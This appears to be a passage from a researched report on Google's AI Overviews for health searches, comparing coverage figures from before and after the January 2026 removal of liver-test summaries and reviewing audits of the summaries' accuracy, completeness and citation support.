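A switch-off can be temporary, as it was in 2024. Search Engine Roundtable reported that when health summaries returned that June, the search specialist Adam Riemer thought the sources looked better but said he had not checked. Lily Ray, another specialist, agreed that the sourcing seemed to be improving. If Google suspended a class of summaries again, it could publish the test they must pass before returning, so that outsiders would not have to rely on such impressions.

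Correcting the answer would help patients most, because they would get the warning as well as the numbers. Google already knew much of what the correction should say, because the British Liver Trust had written in 2025 that the first summary was accurate only for adult men and that some people with serious liver disease have normal results. But the model writes new text for each search, so Google would have to check that the warning appeared across many wordings and repetitions of a search. Better sources might not be enough, because Xu and colleagues found that the quality of the sources had little to do with whether they supported the summary's claims.

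For blood tests, Google could sensibly have combined all three approaches by removing the reported summaries at once, switching off summaries for questions about normal ranges, and restoring them after clinicians had tested a corrected answer. Patients would have lost little from the switch-off, because most laboratories print their own ranges next to the results. They could have checked the report or asked the doctor who ordered the test.

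The same plan would be harder to apply to the pancreatic cancer summary. Patients need to know what to eat every day and may not have a dietitian to ask. Removing the summary would stop Google from giving harmful advice, but patients would still need to find the right advice elsewhere.

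## Did Google show fewer summaries on health searches afterwards?

No published measurement shows that Google reduced AI Overviews across health searches in general. They appeared on a large share of health searches shortly before Google removed the liver summaries, and on nearly all health questions in tests later in 2026. But nobody has published figures for the same set of health queries from both before and after 11 January, so a moderate cut could have gone unnoticed.

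### How common were health summaries before the removal?

The usual measure is coverage, the share of a given set of queries that trigger an AI Overview. The last health figure before the removal comes from *Healthcare and AI Overviews* by BrightEdge, a company that sells search-marketing software. BrightEdge checked health queries on 22 December each year and found coverage of 59% in 2023, 84% in 2024 and 89% in 2025. The 2023 figure describes the opt-in experiment that came before AI Overviews, so most people searching that December saw no summaries.

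By December 2025, summaries appeared for every treatment and procedure keyword BrightEdge tracked and for 93% of those about symptoms and conditions. They were also common in gastroenterology, the specialty that normally includes liver disease. Coverage there had risen from 41% to 94% in two years, the largest increase of any specialty in BrightEdge's report.

Ahrefs, which also sells search-marketing tools, got a much lower figure. Law's *What Triggers AI Overviews?* analysed 146 million desktop results pages from September 2025. Summaries appeared for 44.1% of the 13.4 million medical keywords, compared with 20.5% of keywords on all subjects.

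Other marketing firms' results fall between these two. The agency WebFX found summaries on about 51% of more than 130,000 health queries (Velasquez, 2025, *AI Overviews in Healthcare*). SE Ranking reported them on more than 82% of health searches in Germany (Deda, 2026, *Health-related AI Overviews turn to YouTube 2–3x more than trusted medical sites*).

Both results also appeared in articles published after the removal, which makes them look newer than they are. Deda's article came out on 14 January 2026, but SE Ranking had collected its sample of German searches in December. Search Engine Journal's *Google Health AI Overviews Cite YouTube More Than Any Hospital Site* reported the 82% figure alongside the news of the removal. Stacker's *AI overviews in healthcare* (2026) republished the WebFX study in March, six months after it first came out, with the claim that summaries "now appear" at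 that rate.

### Why do the estimates differ so much?

Timing explains little of the gap between Ahrefs and BrightEdge. BrightEdge's *Google's AI Overview Rollout Reveals Clear Intent Hierarchy* put health coverage at 83.6% in September 2025, the month of the Ahrefs data. That was about 40 percentage points higher than Ahrefs' figure.

Most of the difference probably comes from the choice of keywords. Ahrefs used software to label the medical keywords in a huge general database. BrightEdge tracks a list of keywords divided into specialties and topics such as symptoms and treatments. Informational searches like these often trigger a summary. BrightEdge does not publish the list or its length.

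How often summaries appear also depends on the length and form of the queries. Law found them on 9.5% of one-word keywords and 46.4% of those with seven or more words. The rate was 57.9% for questions and 15.5% for other keywords. About 12% of all Ahrefs keywords were questions, so the overall rate was 20.5%. If 80% had been questions, the overall rate would have been about 49%, even if Google had changed nothing.

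Differences in method may also explain part of the gap between the Ahrefs and BrightEdge figures. Ahrefs looked only at desktop pages, while BrightEdge does not specify a device. Ahrefs also counts each keyword once, regardless of how often people search for it, so its 44.1% is the share of medical keywords, not of actual searches, that bring up a summary. Weighting by popularity would change BrightEdge's figure little, because coverage was 88% or 89% for all but its least-searched keywords.

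Both companies sell tools for tracking AI Overviews, so they profit when marketers worry about the summaries. This is a reason to be careful with their more dramatic conclusions, but it doesn't explain why one found twice the coverage of the other. The academic paper *Information diversity and authority shifts in Google’s AI overviews* (Sünkler, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2026) found summaries on 87.7% of 900 health queries on Google's US site, which is close to the higher figure.

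Ahrefs' numbers are easier to check because Law gives the counts behind each percentage. BrightEdge's are more useful for following trends, though small changes in them mean little. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Surges Across 9 Industries* gives BrightEdge's health figure for December 2025 as 88%, not 89%.

### Which health searches had no summary?

BrightEdge found no AI Overviews in December 2025 for several classes of health search:

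- searches for local doctors, such as "dermatologist near me"
- searches about self-harm and suicide
- searches about addiction
- terms for crisis intervention
- the names of specific eating disorders, such as anorexia and bulimia

The local searches had changed most. All of them triggered a summary in 2023, 14% did in 2024 and none did in 2025. BrightEdge reports little or no coverage of the other classes in all three years and concludes that Google excluded them as a matter of policy. That is plausible, since Google says it limits summaries on highly sensitive topics, but it has not published a list of excluded health subjects.

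Ahrefs found low but nonzero rates of summaries in similar categories: 7.9% of local searches of all kinds, 7.7% of self-harm keywords and 12.6% of keywords about drugs. These categories do not match BrightEdge's exactly, and the two companies measured three months apart. BrightEdge may also have found no summaries because it tracked few queries in each category. If 7.7% of self-harm queries triggered a summary and BrightEdge tracked only ten of them, it would have about a 45% chance of finding none.

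The zero for named eating disorders seems to conflict with the Guardian's first investigation, in which the charity Mind criticised summaries on that subject. But BrightEdge's wider eating-disorder category had 63% coverage, up from 32% in 2023. The two findings could both be correct if Google withheld summaries when people typed the name of a disorder but showed them for related searches about food, weight or symptoms.

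A block of this kind would miss many of the people it should protect, because someone who has not been diagnosed, or doesn't think of their behaviour as an illness, may never type "bulimia". BrightEdge's summary obscures this gap by listing mental health among the subjects that Google consistently excludes, although its own figure for mental and behavioural health was also 63%.

BrightEdge's report did not list test results as a separate exclusion. The closest category was searches for medical images, such as "MRI results interpretation" and "broken ankle x-ray", where AI Overview coverage fell from 45% in 2023 to 30% in 2025. BrightEdge attributes the low coverage to the difficulty of answering such searches in text. That reason would not apply to liver values, which can be listed in text.

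### What did researchers measure after January?

The earliest health figure from after the removal covers 14 January to 24 April 2026. According to Tobitt, the search-data company Sistrix estimated that an AI Overview appeared 72% of the time when Google's UK results included pages from the health sections of major news brands. The estimate covers only three titles, The Sun (87%), The Independent (70%) and the Daily Mail (59%), so it reflects the health searches in which they rank well. These may include few searches for laboratory ranges.

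Sistrix probably has the data for a comparison with 2025, because it could trace other sections back in time. Coverage for The Times's travel section fell from a peak of 53% in December to 45% in mid-April, though the Guardian's investigation had nothing to do with travel. A similar drop in health would therefore not by itself have shown that Google was reacting to the Guardian.

The audit by Xu and colleagues in March and April 2026 found a much lower rate, with 74 of 278 health queries (26.6%) triggering a summary. With so few queries, the margin of error puts the rate between about 21% and 32%, and that range should be somewhat wider because some queries appeared more than once. The health rate was higher than the audit's 13.7% for all queries but lower than its 64.7% for questions.

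The difference between BrightEdge's 89% from December and this 26.6% does not show that Google removed 70% of its health summaries, because Xu and colleagues used trending searches. Many of these were short and tied to the news, and Google tries to avoid summarising breaking news. In the Ahrefs data from before the removal, only 6.3% of the most news-related keywords had a summary.

Comparing health with other subjects within each dataset is somewhat safer. Before the removal, health coverage was 2.2 times the overall rate at Ahrefs and about 1.9 times at BrightEdge. It was also about 1.9 times the overall rate in the audit by Xu and colleagues. These ratios give no sign that Google had singled out health for a large cut, but the evidence is weak because half of the audit's queries were about sport, where summaries are rare, and that makes health coverage look high by comparison.

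Audits that used questions as searches found summaries for nearly all of them. Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, sent Google 499 English queries from Milan between 20 June and 10 July. The queries came from a public collection of questions that people had typed into Bing. Google showed a summary for 97.0% of them, and for at least 90% in every subject, including health. In September, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, got summaries for 96.4% of health questions. Half of those questions were at least 31 words long.

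These results rule out a general ban on health summaries in the summer and autumn of 2026. They cannot show whether summaries became less common in January and then recovered, because neither team ran its questions before the removal.

BrightEdge published more health data in August 2026 in *Institution or Platform*, which measures how often AI Overviews cite particular websites, such as YouTube. It doesn't report how many health searches trigger a summary, and its weekly health series starts in June. BrightEdge may have an unpublished health series that covers January, since it was evidently still tracking coverage by industry in April, when it reported an expansion in finance.

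### Which figures can be compared across the removal?

Only one published series includes the months on both sides of 11 January. BrightEdge's *AI Overviews at the One-Year Mark* puts monthly coverage for nine industries combined at about 46% in December 2025, 47% in January 2026 and 48% in February. The report came out on 12 February, so the last figure covers less than half a month. It does not give a separate figure for health.

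| Source | Period | Health coverage | Comparable across 11 January? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BrightEdge, health keywords | 22 December 2023, 2024 and 2025 | 59%, 84%, 89% | No, it stops before the removal |
| Law (Ahrefs) | September 2025 | 44.1% | No, it covers one month |
| BrightEdge, nine industries | February 2025 to February 2026 | Not given separately | Yes, but only for all industries together |
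| Sistrix, three news sites | 14 January to 24 April 2026 | 72% | No, the published estimate starts after the removal |
| Xu and colleagues | 13 March to 21 April 2026 | 26.6% | No, it starts after the removal |
| Li and colleagues | 20 June to 10 July 2026 | At least 90% | No, it starts after the removal |
| BrightEdge, cited websites | June to August 2026 | Not measured | No, it does not measure coverage |

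If Google had removed every health summary, the nine-industry series would probably have shown it. Assuming health made up one ninth of the keywords and had 89% coverage, the removal would have lowered overall coverage by about ten percentage points, but overall coverage rose by one point a month. Removing one in ten health summaries would have lowered it by only one point, which growth in other industries could have hidden.

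BrightEdge had detected a broad cut before. In June 2024, after the answers about glue and rocks, its tracker showed the share of queries with an AI Overview falling from 11% to 7%, according to MediaPost's *Google AI Overviews Drop In Search, OpenAI ChatGPT Hides Referral Traffic*. A cut of that size across all subjects in January 2026 should have been just as visible.

### Could these figures reveal the loss of a few liver queries?

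The removals were too small to show up in any of these figures. Even if both "normal range" queries were among Ahrefs' 13.4 million medical keywords, losing their summaries would lower coverage by about 0.000015 percentage points. Removing the summaries for all 240 phrasings counted earlier would lower it by less than 0.002 points. BrightEdge rounds its health figures to whole percentages and says they still moved by about five points a month in late 2025.

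In a list of 900 queries, removing summaries from two would change the rate by about 0.2 percentage points. A smaller sample would be more sensitive to each query, but less likely to include the affected ones. The trending searches that Xu and colleagues used probably included no liver reference ranges, since people look those up when they get their own test results, not because of the news.

The tracking companies' databases record individual keywords, so they might still help. BrightEdge says it tracked health coverage daily from November 2023 to December 2025, and Ahrefs lets customers list the keywords that trigger a summary. If either company was tracking "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" in January 2026, its records could narrow down when the summary disappeared and show whether it came back. Neither has published such a history.

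## How accurate and well sourced were health summaries later in 2026?

The main weakness of AI Overviews on health in September 2026 was missing information. Agnoli and colleagues at Northwestern University sent Google 3,611 health questions between 16 and 18 September and graded the summaries against physicians' criteria. Most summaries passed a general check for factual errors, but they earned 38.2% of the available points, and the pages they cited often did not support them. Other researchers published much better figures, largely because they used easier questions or counted mistakes differently.

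### How does HealthBench score an answer?

The questions came from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations that OpenAI published for testing AI models. The people asking include patients and health professionals (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, 2025). For each conversation, physicians wrote a list of criteria worth between −10 and +10 points. Positive criteria describe what a good answer should contain, such as a statement that antibiotics do not treat viral infections (+7), and negative criteria describe what it should avoid, such as recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one (−8).

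An answer's score is the total for all the criteria it meets, divided by the sum of the positive points. Suppose someone asks, "My liver tests are normal, so can I skip my follow-up appointment?" The criteria and answers in this example are invented:

| Criterion | Points | Summary A | Summary B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| States that normal results do not rule out liver disease | +8 | 0 | 0 |
| Advises the person to keep the appointment | +7 | 0 | 0 |
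| Tells the person to use the laboratory's own ranges | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| States that normal results mean the liver is healthy | −8 | 0 | −8 |
| Score | 20 available | 5/20 = 25% | −3/20 = −15% |

Summary A scores only 25%, although nothing in it is false. Summary B scores below zero because of one dangerous sentence. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), the official method averages the scores of all the answers and only then changes a negative average to zero.

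Each criterion also belongs to one of five categories. Accuracy covers whether the content is medically correct and indicates uncertainty where the evidence is weak. Completeness covers whether it includes the steps, caveats and warning signs that a patient needs to know. The other three are communication quality, awareness of the person's situation, and following instructions.

### What did the summaries get right and wrong?

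Agnoli and colleagues left out conversations that were not in English, were too vague to answer or concerned administrative tasks. They sent the rest to Google word for word, with the location set to the United States. Google returned a summary for 96.4% of them. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then judged 3,474 usable summaries against 41,180 criteria in total, with a median of 12 per summary.

| Measure | Summaries it applied to | Result |
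| --- | --- | --- |
| All criteria | 3,474 | 38.2% of available points |
| Accuracy | 3,016 | 54.2% of available points |
| Completeness | 2,922 | 21.6% of available points |
| Communication quality | 1,628 | 64.7% of available points |
| General check for factual errors | 861 | 93.4% passed |
| Referring emergencies with the right urgency | 413 | 94.9% did so |
| Specific inaccurate or harmful claim named in the criteria | 2,065 | 22.2% contained one |

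Google's summaries earned about 54 out of every 100 accuracy points. They lost about 41 by leaving out correct statements that the physicians wanted and about 5 through stated errors. Omissions accounted for 89% of the lost points and errors for 11%, so the score does not mean that nearly half of what Google wrote was false.

The liver summaries, as the British Liver Trust described them, had the same kind of fault. They would lose points under HealthBench for omitting a warning about normal results, even if every number was right. But the physicians' criteria vary in importance, and many omissions in the audit were probably less dangerous than that one.

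In *Google AI Overviews and AI Mode*, NHS librarians similarly found that the two features were generally good at picking out the main themes of policy and clinical topics but often left out significant detail and context.

In the audit, physicians had named a specific claim to avoid for 2,065 of the summaries, and 22.2% of these (about 458) contained such a claim. That is 13% of all the summaries graded. One claim to avoid was a recommendation for a blood test every two weeks for a drug that can reach toxic levels within days. The overall error rate is unknown because the other questions had no list of specific mistakes to look for.

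The general check seems to have missed many of these errors. Agnoli and colleagues report that 28% of the summaries that passed it contained a claim that the specific criteria flagged. A grader looking for any factual error may overlook one that a physician would know to expect. Some flagged claims may also have been poor advice, which a check for factual errors might not catch.

Google did best on emergencies. About 21 of the 413 relevant summaries failed to send the person for care with the right urgency, which is much better than the 58% that Common Sense Media found for mental health prompts. The prompts were very different, though, and a description of uncontrolled bleeding is easier to recognise as an emergency than a remark about feeling better after vomiting.

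The HealthBench category closest to the liver searches is "health data tasks", which includes interpreting laboratory results. The audit covered only 66 summaries in this category. They earned 35.8% of the available points for accuracy and completeness combined, and of the 55 checked for a named mistake, 9 contained one. The group is too small and too mixed to show how well Google explained blood tests.

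### How much do the scores depend on the test?

OpenAI designed HealthBench for chatbots, so its questions are much longer than most searches. The longest one in the audit had 899 words, while "lft reference range", one of the queries the Guardian tried in January, has three. The team also joined the user's messages from multi-turn conversations into single searches that few people would type into Google.

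To test whether question length affected the results, Agnoli and colleagues repeated their analysis on 1,714 single-turn questions of 44 words or fewer. The combined score for accuracy and completeness was 39.6%, almost the same as the 39.3% for the full set, so the very long questions do not explain the low scores. This is weaker evidence about short keyword searches, because 44 words is still long for a Google search.

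The criteria also favour longer answers, which have more room for the content that physicians want. The summaries averaged 283 words, somewhat shorter than the chatbot answers for which OpenAI developed the criteria, and longer summaries tended to score slightly higher. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) shows how large this effect can be. On a difficult part of HealthBench, the model KMed-31B scored 41.87 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 38.29. After an adjustment for length, Claude Opus 5 led by 31.97 to 25.25.

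The completeness score of 21.6% is therefore partly a result of judging a short summary by the standard of a long consultation. A summary can leave out several of the physicians' points and still be useful, though brevity doesn't excuse an omission that could lead someone to skip treatment.

The 38.2% score is also not comparable to a failing mark in a school exam, because capable models can score low on HealthBench. Ravichandran and colleagues, who work for a company that makes a medical assistant, list scores of 46% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 19% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those scores come from the benchmark's 1,000 hardest conversations, so they cannot be used to rank AI Overviews against the two models.

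The automated grader is another source of uncertainty. Agnoli and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on 3,000 chatbot answers that physicians had already graded. It agreed with the physicians slightly more than they agreed with one another (0.707 versus 0.681, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the test used only HealthBench's 34 shared criteria, while about 85% of the criteria in the audit were specific to one conversation. The grader could be better or worse at judging those.

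Human judgement is not a firm standard here either. In 94.1% of the cases analysed in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), exactly two physicians graded the answer, so there was no majority when they disagreed. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival benchmark, also objects that HealthBench gives no clear reason why one criterion is worth more than another. Different weights would change the 38.2% figure but not the specific errors that the audit found.

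The team collected all its summaries in three days, so the results cover only a short period in September. The paper does not include a reply from Google.

### Why did another test find 91% accuracy?

In April 2026, The New York Times published a test with a much higher accuracy figure. The Star reprinted the article as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026). At the Times's request, the AI start-up Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026. The summaries gave the right answer 85% of the time in October and 91% in February. Google switched from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3 between the two rounds.

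Oumi used SimpleQA, an OpenAI collection of difficult factual questions with known answers. The newspaper gave the example of a search for when Bob Marley's home became a museum. The AI Overview gave the year as 1987, but the museum opened in 1986.

A summary passed this test if it answered the question correctly. Oumi explains in a blog post that it did not grade the accuracy of the summary's other facts. Omissions didn't count against a summary that contained the answer. A liver summary with a correct upper limit for ALT would pass a test like this even if it didn't warn readers about normal results. The same summary could score very low on HealthBench. This difference in scoring, along with the harder medical questions, explains much of the gap between 91% and 54.2%.

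Google rejected the findings. "This study has serious holes," said Ned Adriance, a Google spokesperson. He said the questions did not reflect what people search for. Google also pointed out that SimpleQA contains some wrong answers. According to Oumi, Google prefers its own corrected version, which has about a quarter of the questions. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two versions are within about three percentage points of each other.

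A three-point difference would leave most summaries correct, but it could be a third of the 9% error rate. Google's complaint about the choice of questions is stronger, because people who search for something easy should get a correct answer more often than Oumi did, and the test was not designed to measure medical advice.

The same objection applies to the article's figure of tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, so a 9% error rate would mean about 51 million wrong answers an hour. This assumes that every search produces a summary. If only 18% do, as in the Pew team's data from March 2025, the figure falls to about 9 million, and it would fall further if ordinary questions are easier.

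Oumi tested the same set of questions before and after January and found that accuracy on general facts improved over a period in which Google changed the model. None of the health studies repeated its measurements in this way, so they cannot show whether medical summaries became better or worse after the Guardian's reports.

### Conflicting answers about pregnancy and babies

Hu and colleagues audited Google's health summaries before the removal. They released the audit in November 2025, seven months after collecting the results pages. Their 1,508 questions came from a public collection of Bing searches and included reworded versions of some. Google showed summaries for 84% of the questions.

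Human coders rated 97% of these summaries as highly relevant, meaning that they addressed every part of the question. The coders compared each summary with any featured snippet on the same page, not with a medical standard. About a third of the pairs conflicted when the coders compared the full text, and 40.7% conflicted when they compared only the highlighted words. For questions beginning with "when", 57.4% of the pairs had conflicting numbers.

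When an AI Overview and a featured snippet conflict, the conflict alone does not show which is wrong. Asked about eating feta in pregnancy, the AI Overview warned that it could be unsafe, while the featured snippet listed feta as a safe food. Both could be correct about different cheeses, but to make sense of either answer, readers needed to know that the danger comes mainly from feta made with unpasteurised milk. Such milk can carry listeria, a bacterium that can cause miscarriage.

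The summary was sometimes more helpful than the snippet. When the question was whether pregnant women can eat ice cream, Google's summary specified pasteurised milk and no raw eggs, while the snippet gave general advice about sugary treats. The researchers also found no significant sign that summaries simply confirmed what a question's wording implied. Asking whether something was "safe" or "unsafe" did not reliably change the tone of the answer.

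These summaries rarely suggested consulting a health professional, whereas 94.9% of the emergency summaries in the Northwestern audit made a proper referral. The results are compatible because the emergency questions were chosen for their urgency. Neither Hu and colleagues' paper nor the Northwestern paper includes a reply from Google.

### Did the cited pages support the summaries?

An answer can be correct even if the cited pages don't support it, so researchers measure this support, called grounding, separately from accuracy. In one summary from the Northwestern audit, Google told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of the cited pages contained that instruction.

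Agnoli and colleagues divided the summaries into 24,060 statements, each usually a paragraph or bullet point. They could check only 12,175 of these against a cited page. Most of the rest were factual statements without a citation (20.8% of the total) or headings and conversational text (17.8%). Some others cited a page that the researchers could not open.

They used HallOumi, a model from Oumi that compares statements with source documents. It found support for 47.1% of the statements it checked. Two people then judged 100 statements by hand, which showed that HallOumi was too strict. It had recognised 51 of the 67 statements that the human coders considered supported (76.1%), and 30 of the 33 that they considered unsupported (90.9%). The researchers corrected for both kinds of mistake:

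Corrected share = (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) ≈ 0.567

Cited pages supported an estimated 57% of the statements. The plausible range is wide, from 45% to 69%, because the correction relies on only 100 human judgements. If the uncited factual statements also count as unsupported, the estimate drops to about 40%.

Other researchers found more support, but they used different definitions:

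| Researchers | Searches | Where support could come from | Share supported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches, March and April 2026 | Full text of any page cited in the summary | 89.0% of claims |
| Oumi | Factual questions, February 2026 | Only the passages that Google's links pointed to | 67% of claims |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions, September 2026 | Full text of the pages cited for that statement | 56.7% of statements, after correction |

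If the first sentence of a summary states a fact that appears only on the page cited for the second sentence, Xu and colleagues would count that fact as supported, but Agnoli and colleagues would not. The stricter rule better reflects what readers find when they click the link beside a sentence, while the looser rule is better for finding claims that none of the sources support.

Xu and colleagues also split the summaries into 98,020 individual facts, many of them about sport and entertainment. Of these, 7.0% did not appear in the cited text, 2.7% contradicted it, and 1.4% had conflicting support. Their questions were simpler, and they used a different model to check the claims. Agnoli and colleagues say they used the same checking model as Oumi did for the newspaper test, but Oumi says it used an improved, unreleased version called HallOumi++. Therefore, no pair of figures in the table isolates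 the effect of asking about health.

Oumi's results also look worse when counted by summary rather than by claim. In February, 56% of the correct answers came in summaries with at least one unsupported claim, up from 37% in October. Only 39% of all summaries were both correct and fully supported. A single unsupported claim fails a whole summary, which is why most summaries could fail even though 67% of claims were supported.

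Accuracy and grounding evidently do not have to improve together. In Oumi's test, Google's summaries became more accurate while their citations became less reliable. In the Northwestern audit, how well a summary was grounded had almost no relationship to its score for accuracy and completeness. Summaries without citations scored 40.4%, compared with 39.2% for those with citations.

Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the model may answer partly from what it learned in training, or that Google may look for matching pages after the model has written the text. They could not test either idea. A link beside a medical claim is poor evidence that the claim is right. To check, a patient would have to open the page and find the statement there, which few people do.

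The studies also seem to disagree about the quality of the pages the summaries cited. Agnoli and colleagues found that pages in the top five ordinary results scored slightly higher than the summaries' sources on four of six measures, such as naming a qualified author or disclosing conflicts of interest. The Cleveland Clinic, for instance, supplied 8.0% of the ordinary results but 4.7% of the citations. Xu and colleagues had found that the websites cited in summaries were more credible than those on the first page of results.

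Xu and colleagues rated whole websites across the entire first page of results, whereas the Northwestern team rated individual pages from only the top five results. The Northwestern team also left out Reddit threads, which made up about 12% of the ordinary results in the pregnancy and baby-care audit. Leaving them out makes ordinary search look better. The summaries' sources may well be worse than the top few results for a health question but better than the first page of results as a whole.

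### Should Google switch off summaries for risky questions?

Agnoli and colleagues urge Google to turn off AI Overviews for health questions that are too complex or risky, or have the summaries refer people asking them to a doctor. They also want Google to hold the summaries to its usual standards for ranking health pages, perhaps by preferring academic and government sources.

Their results give only limited support for choosing by risk. Questions they classed as high risk scored highest for accuracy and completeness combined, at 52.4%, compared with 43.4% for medium risk and 26.7% for low risk. Much of that advantage came from advice to seek care. Without the criteria on referrals, high-risk questions scored 35.9%, below medium risk (41.3%) but above low risk (22.5%).

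The high-risk class also combined two different groups. Among emergency questions with a named mistake, 13.0% of the summaries contained one. The share was 35.4% for questions that tested whether an answer went into enough depth, the worst result for any theme. Removing the summaries for both groups would take away many good emergency referrals along with the bad advice. Google could instead keep a short instruction to get urgent help and leave out the rest of the summary.

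Complexity would be hard to use as a rule because the researchers measured it by counting the physicians' criteria, and Google has no such criteria for an ordinary search. Summaries scored much higher on the simplest questions (76.7%) than on those of medium (28.8%) or high complexity (35.7%). But part of this difference comes from the grading, because many of the simplest questions had only general criteria that most summaries met.

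Better sources might not improve the answers much either, because source quality was only weakly related to the scores. The audit also cannot show that people would have received more accurate or more complete advice by reading the top few pages instead of a summary, because Agnoli and colleagues rated the ordinary results as sources but did not grade them against the physicians' criteria.
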